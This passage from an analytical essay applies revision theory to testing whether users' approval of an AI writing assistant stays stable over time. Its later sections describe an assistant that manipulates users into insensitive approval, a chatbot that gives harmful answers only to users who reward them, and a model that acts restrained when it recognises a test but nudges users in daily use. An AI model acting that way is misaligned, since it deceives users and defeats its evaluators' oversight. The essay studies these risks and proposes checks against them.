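One way to reduce the testing is to find out which verdicts depend on which behaviours. For sentences, Löwe uses a *dependency graph*, with an arrow from each sentence to every sentence it mentions. For the assistant, an arrow would run from each behaviour to every behaviour that affects the user's verdict on it. If a finite graph has no loops, every verdict settles at the same value whatever the starting hypothesis, within as many revisions as there are behaviours. (Löwe also presents a paradox of Stephen Yablo's that has no loop, but it needs infinitely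 many sentences.) Loops don't always cause trouble, but only behaviours on a loop, or with arrows leading to one, need the full test. If the twenty behaviours fall into five groups of four with no arrows between groups, 5 × 16 = 80 hypotheses are enough.

The designer could use 21 groups of people to find which behaviours affect people's judgements. The assistant shows one group none of the twenty behaviours and shows each of the other groups a different one, and everyone judges all twenty. This takes 8,085 people and misses effects that appear only when behaviours are combined. For example, a user might want a weekly report of the assistant's changes only if it both rewrites her texts and sends them without showing her. Testing either behaviour alone wouldn't reveal this.

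The designer can also pick starting hypotheses at random. If 59 random starts all lead to the same verdict, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of starts lead elsewhere, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. But 5% of all the hypotheses is more than 52,000, and the product's default setting could be one of them. The designer should therefore test the defaults of actual products as well as random starts.

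An opponent may find a troublesome starting hypothesis faster than random search would. Kühnberger, Löwe and colleagues (2004), in *Comparing inductive and circular definitions*, imagine a game between a "revisionist" and a "spoiler". The revisionist supplies a revision rule, the spoiler supplies a starting hypothesis, and a machine displays the resulting sequence. The revisionist wins if the item being tested is eventually in the defined set and stays there. A spoiler with limited resources can use only hypotheses she can describe, and they offer this as an argument for restricting which starting hypotheses count. A company could pay outsiders to look for a starting hypothesis that overturns a settled verdict. If they fail, that is some evidence for the verdict, and it is stronger the more skilled they are and the harder they tried.

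### Why there is no general shortcut

The full theory of revision has no general method of calculation, which would make much of this searching unnecessary. Gupta and Belnap left open whether their two main systems, S\* and S#, have a complete calculus, meaning a set of axioms and rules that a computer could check and that proves exactly the sentences valid on a given definition. Philip Kremer's *The Gupta-Belnap systems S# and S\* are not axiomatisable* (1993) showed that neither does.

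According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kremer used a link with *inductive definitions*, which add the things a term applies to in stages and never remove any. He proved that revision can define every concept that has an inductive definition. He also found that for some circular definitions the set of valid sentences has complexity at least Π¹₂, and G. A. Antonelli proved that the complexity never exceeds Π¹₂. Π¹₂ statements have the form "for every set of numbers X there is a set of numbers Y such that …", where the rest quantifies only over individual numbers. "This sentence has a proof" is far simpler, because it claims only that there is a number that encodes the proof.

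Löwe considers Π¹₂ uncomfortably complicated. Fully varied sequences, which gave the intuitive answer for the hemi-tautology, reach Π¹₃, which adds a third clause, "such that for every set of numbers Z …".

The theory's high complexity comes from the range of starting hypotheses and the freedom allowed at limit stages, not from revision itself. Kühnberger and colleagues show that the complexity falls below the full Π¹₂ if one allows only fairly simple starting hypotheses and makes every unsettled verdict false at limit stages, as Herzberger did. Allowing either all starting hypotheses or free choice at limits restores the full complexity. A test of finitely many behaviours has no limit stages, but a categorical verdict must still hold from every starting hypothesis, so testing twenty behaviours requires checking about a million hypotheses.

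Some systems that use only finite revision sequences have complete calculi, and Gupta and Belnap gave examples. A proof in such a calculus covers every starting hypothesis at once. For example, if the user wants a copy of her original whatever the assistant does, it follows in one step that K is settled. The designer still has to establish that premise by asking people.

For a finite list of behaviours, the revision rule is a *Boolean network*, a set of yes-or-no variables, each with a formula that computes its next value from the current values. *Boolean Networks with Multi-Expressions and Parameters* (2014) shows that finding a fixed point is equivalent to deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given formula. That problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed fixed point takes one revision, but no known method of finding one is fast for every network.

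*Complexity of limit-cycle problems in Boolean networks* (2020) proves that deciding whether a network has a cycle of a given length is also NP-complete. It cites the same result for deciding whether a fixed point attracts any hypothesis other than itself.

Revising the habits in turn doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Complexity of Boolean automata networks under block-parallel update modes* (2024) notes that the usual ways of taking turns preserve the fixed points, so they can change only the cycles. Deciding whether some order of turns avoids all cycles of a given length appears to be even harder than NP-complete problems.

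These worst-case results matter less for the assistant than they may seem to. Given the formulas for twenty behaviours, an ordinary computer can check every hypothesis in seconds, although sixty behaviours would produce more than 10¹⁸ hypotheses. The designer's main problem is finding out what the formulas are.

### A fixed budget of revisions

A company can pay for only a limited number of rounds, N. This limit is much like the revision strength in the S#N systems, which allow every verdict the same number of further revisions. But S#N revises hypotheses that already recur, while a test starts from arbitrary ones, so it may need more rounds. For any finite list of behaviours, some N is large enough, but no single N is large enough for every list.

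Suppose the assistant has twenty levels of independence, from correcting typing errors to sending finished reports. The user endorses the lowest level unconditionally, and each higher level once she has lived with the one below it. If the first hypothesis is that she endorses none of them, each round adds one level, and after twenty rounds she endorses them all. If the first hypothesis is that she endorses all of them, nothing changes. Every other first hypothesis also leads to full endorsement, so all twenty verdicts are categorical.

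With a budget of five rounds, the run from "none" ends with five levels endorsed and fifteen that the principal has rejected every time. A designer who compared this with the run from "all" would wrongly conclude that those fifteen verdicts depend on the start. The designer can avoid this mistake by noticing that no complete hypothesis has come up twice, so the run isn't finished. It is safer to treat the run's verdicts as unknown than to count any as settled because they haven't changed lately.

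The same check protects against long cycles. With four behaviours, revision could go through all sixteen hypotheses in binary order, from 0000 to 1111 and back to 0000. The first digit would then change only every eighth round, so it could easily look settled in a test of five rounds.

Noise makes the check less reliable, because a chance error can make an old hypothesis reappear or keep it from reappearing. Graded values may also never repeat exactly. On the gently falling curve r(q) = 0.9 − 0.8q, every start leads to 0.5, but after five rounds the runs that started at 0 and 1 have reached only 0.66 and 0.34. The designer has to notice that the gap between them shrinks by a fifth in each round.

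### Simulated principals

A language model standing in for the user could cover a simulated year in minutes, from any starting point the designer chooses. The results would describe the simulator, so they would be useful only if it predicts how people's verdicts change.

High overall accuracy doesn't show that a simulator of users' verdicts can test stability. Suppose 90% of users keep their January verdict whatever the assistant does. A simulator that always repeats the January verdict is right about those users, but its output is the same under every hypothesis, so the test would classify every behaviour as settled. It is wrong about the users whose verdicts change, and they are the ones for whom the test is needed. The designer should measure the simulator's accuracy among people whose verdicts changed, which requires data from real people before and after long exposure to the assistant.

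The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that simulating people for such a test would be demanding, because a simulator would have to predict both that an AI can change many people's minds and that most of the effect later fades. In the retraining experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulated users exposed harmful behaviour quickly, so simulation can be good at finding failures. But most of those users had fixed standards, so they couldn't show whether a system changes people's standards.

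Errors can also grow from round to round. If the simulator is off by at most e each time, and the slope of the curve is never larger than s in size, the error after N rounds can reach

e × (1 + s + s² + … + s^(N−1)).

With e = 0.02 and the harmless curve's slope of 0.1, the error stays below 0.023. With a slope of 0.8 it can approach 0.1, and with a slope of 2 it can reach 0.62 after five rounds.

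With the S-shaped curve, a real user who starts at q = 0.49 ends at 0.02 under the graded rule. If the simulator overestimates her endorsement by two percentage points each time, the simulated run instead rises to 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.64 and 0.77, and continues towards the top.

The simulator's mistakes about yes-or-no verdicts do less harm when the principal's answer doesn't depend on the hypothesis, because the next round corrects them. For a truth-teller-like behaviour, where her answer matches whatever the hypothesis says, a single mistake switches the run to the other outcome. If the simulator has an independent 5% chance of making a mistake in each round, about 23% of five-round runs contain at least one.

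Simulators therefore seem better suited to finding possible instability than to certifying stability. The company could use them to try thousands of starting points, then test on people the few that seem to overturn a verdict.

### Training a system to pass

If a company rewards its assistant for every verdict that comes out as settled, the assistant can earn the reward by working in ways that the user endorses no matter what she is used to, or by making her verdicts insensitive, so that she gives the same answer from every starting point. A user who no longer notices the difference between two versions of a text gives very stable answers, and so does one who has come to believe that only amateurs polish their own prose. Manipulated approval can be categorical even without this kind of training, and the training would reward the assistant for producing it.

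A system will probably take whichever route is easier. Williams and colleagues found that models learned within a few rounds to win approval by harmful means, although nobody had asked them to. This evidence is indirect, because those models were trained on approval and not on stability. A verdict that is the same from every starting point isn't always a bad sign, since someone who has thought carefully about what she wants will also answer consistently.

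Planted mistakes would help distinguish the two. With the participants' consent, the designer could include rewrites with a clear error, such as a wrong date or a reversed conclusion, and count how many of these rewrites people reject. Suppose new users reject 90% of them, users with a year's experience reject 60%, and both groups endorse rewriting equally often. The experienced users' approval is then weaker evidence that the rewriting is good, because they have become worse at judging it or have stopped checking. This decline could happen without manipulation, because the assistant is usually right, but the designer has reason to distrust their verdicts either way.

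Keeping the results out of training reduces the pressure but does not remove it. If a company built ten candidate models and released the one with the most settled verdicts, it would be selecting for insensitive users even if none of the ten had trained on the test.

### Systems that recognise the test

The test is informative only if the assistant treats participants as it treats everyone else. A capable model may be able to tell them apart, because it may receive the hypothesis as an unusual instruction, such as "never rewrite anything", and simulated users may write more tidily than real ones. If the model comments neutrally during the test but nudges people towards rewriting in daily use, the measured response curve does not apply outside the test.

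Training can produce this kind of selectivity. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learned to give harmful answers only to the 2% of simulated users who rewarded such answers. The chatbot distinguished between users rather than between tests and ordinary use, but it could have passed any test whose participants all resembled the other 98%.

The most direct remedy is to run the test during ordinary use. The company would build each habit into a separate version of the model, assign the versions at random to users working on real drafts, and collect the users' verdicts months later. There would be far fewer signs of a test for the model to detect. But the company would be changing people's skills and preferences to measure them, so it would need their informed consent, and people who know about the test may judge differently.

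An easier check is to compare the assistant's conduct in the test with its conduct in ordinary use. The designer could record how often it rewrites without being asked, or how often its comments mention that it could take over the work. With 385 conversations from each setting, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about seven percentage points. If the assistant is more restrained during the test, the test results don't carry over to ordinary use. Matching conduct is weaker evidence that they do, because the assistant may still differ in ways that nobody measured.
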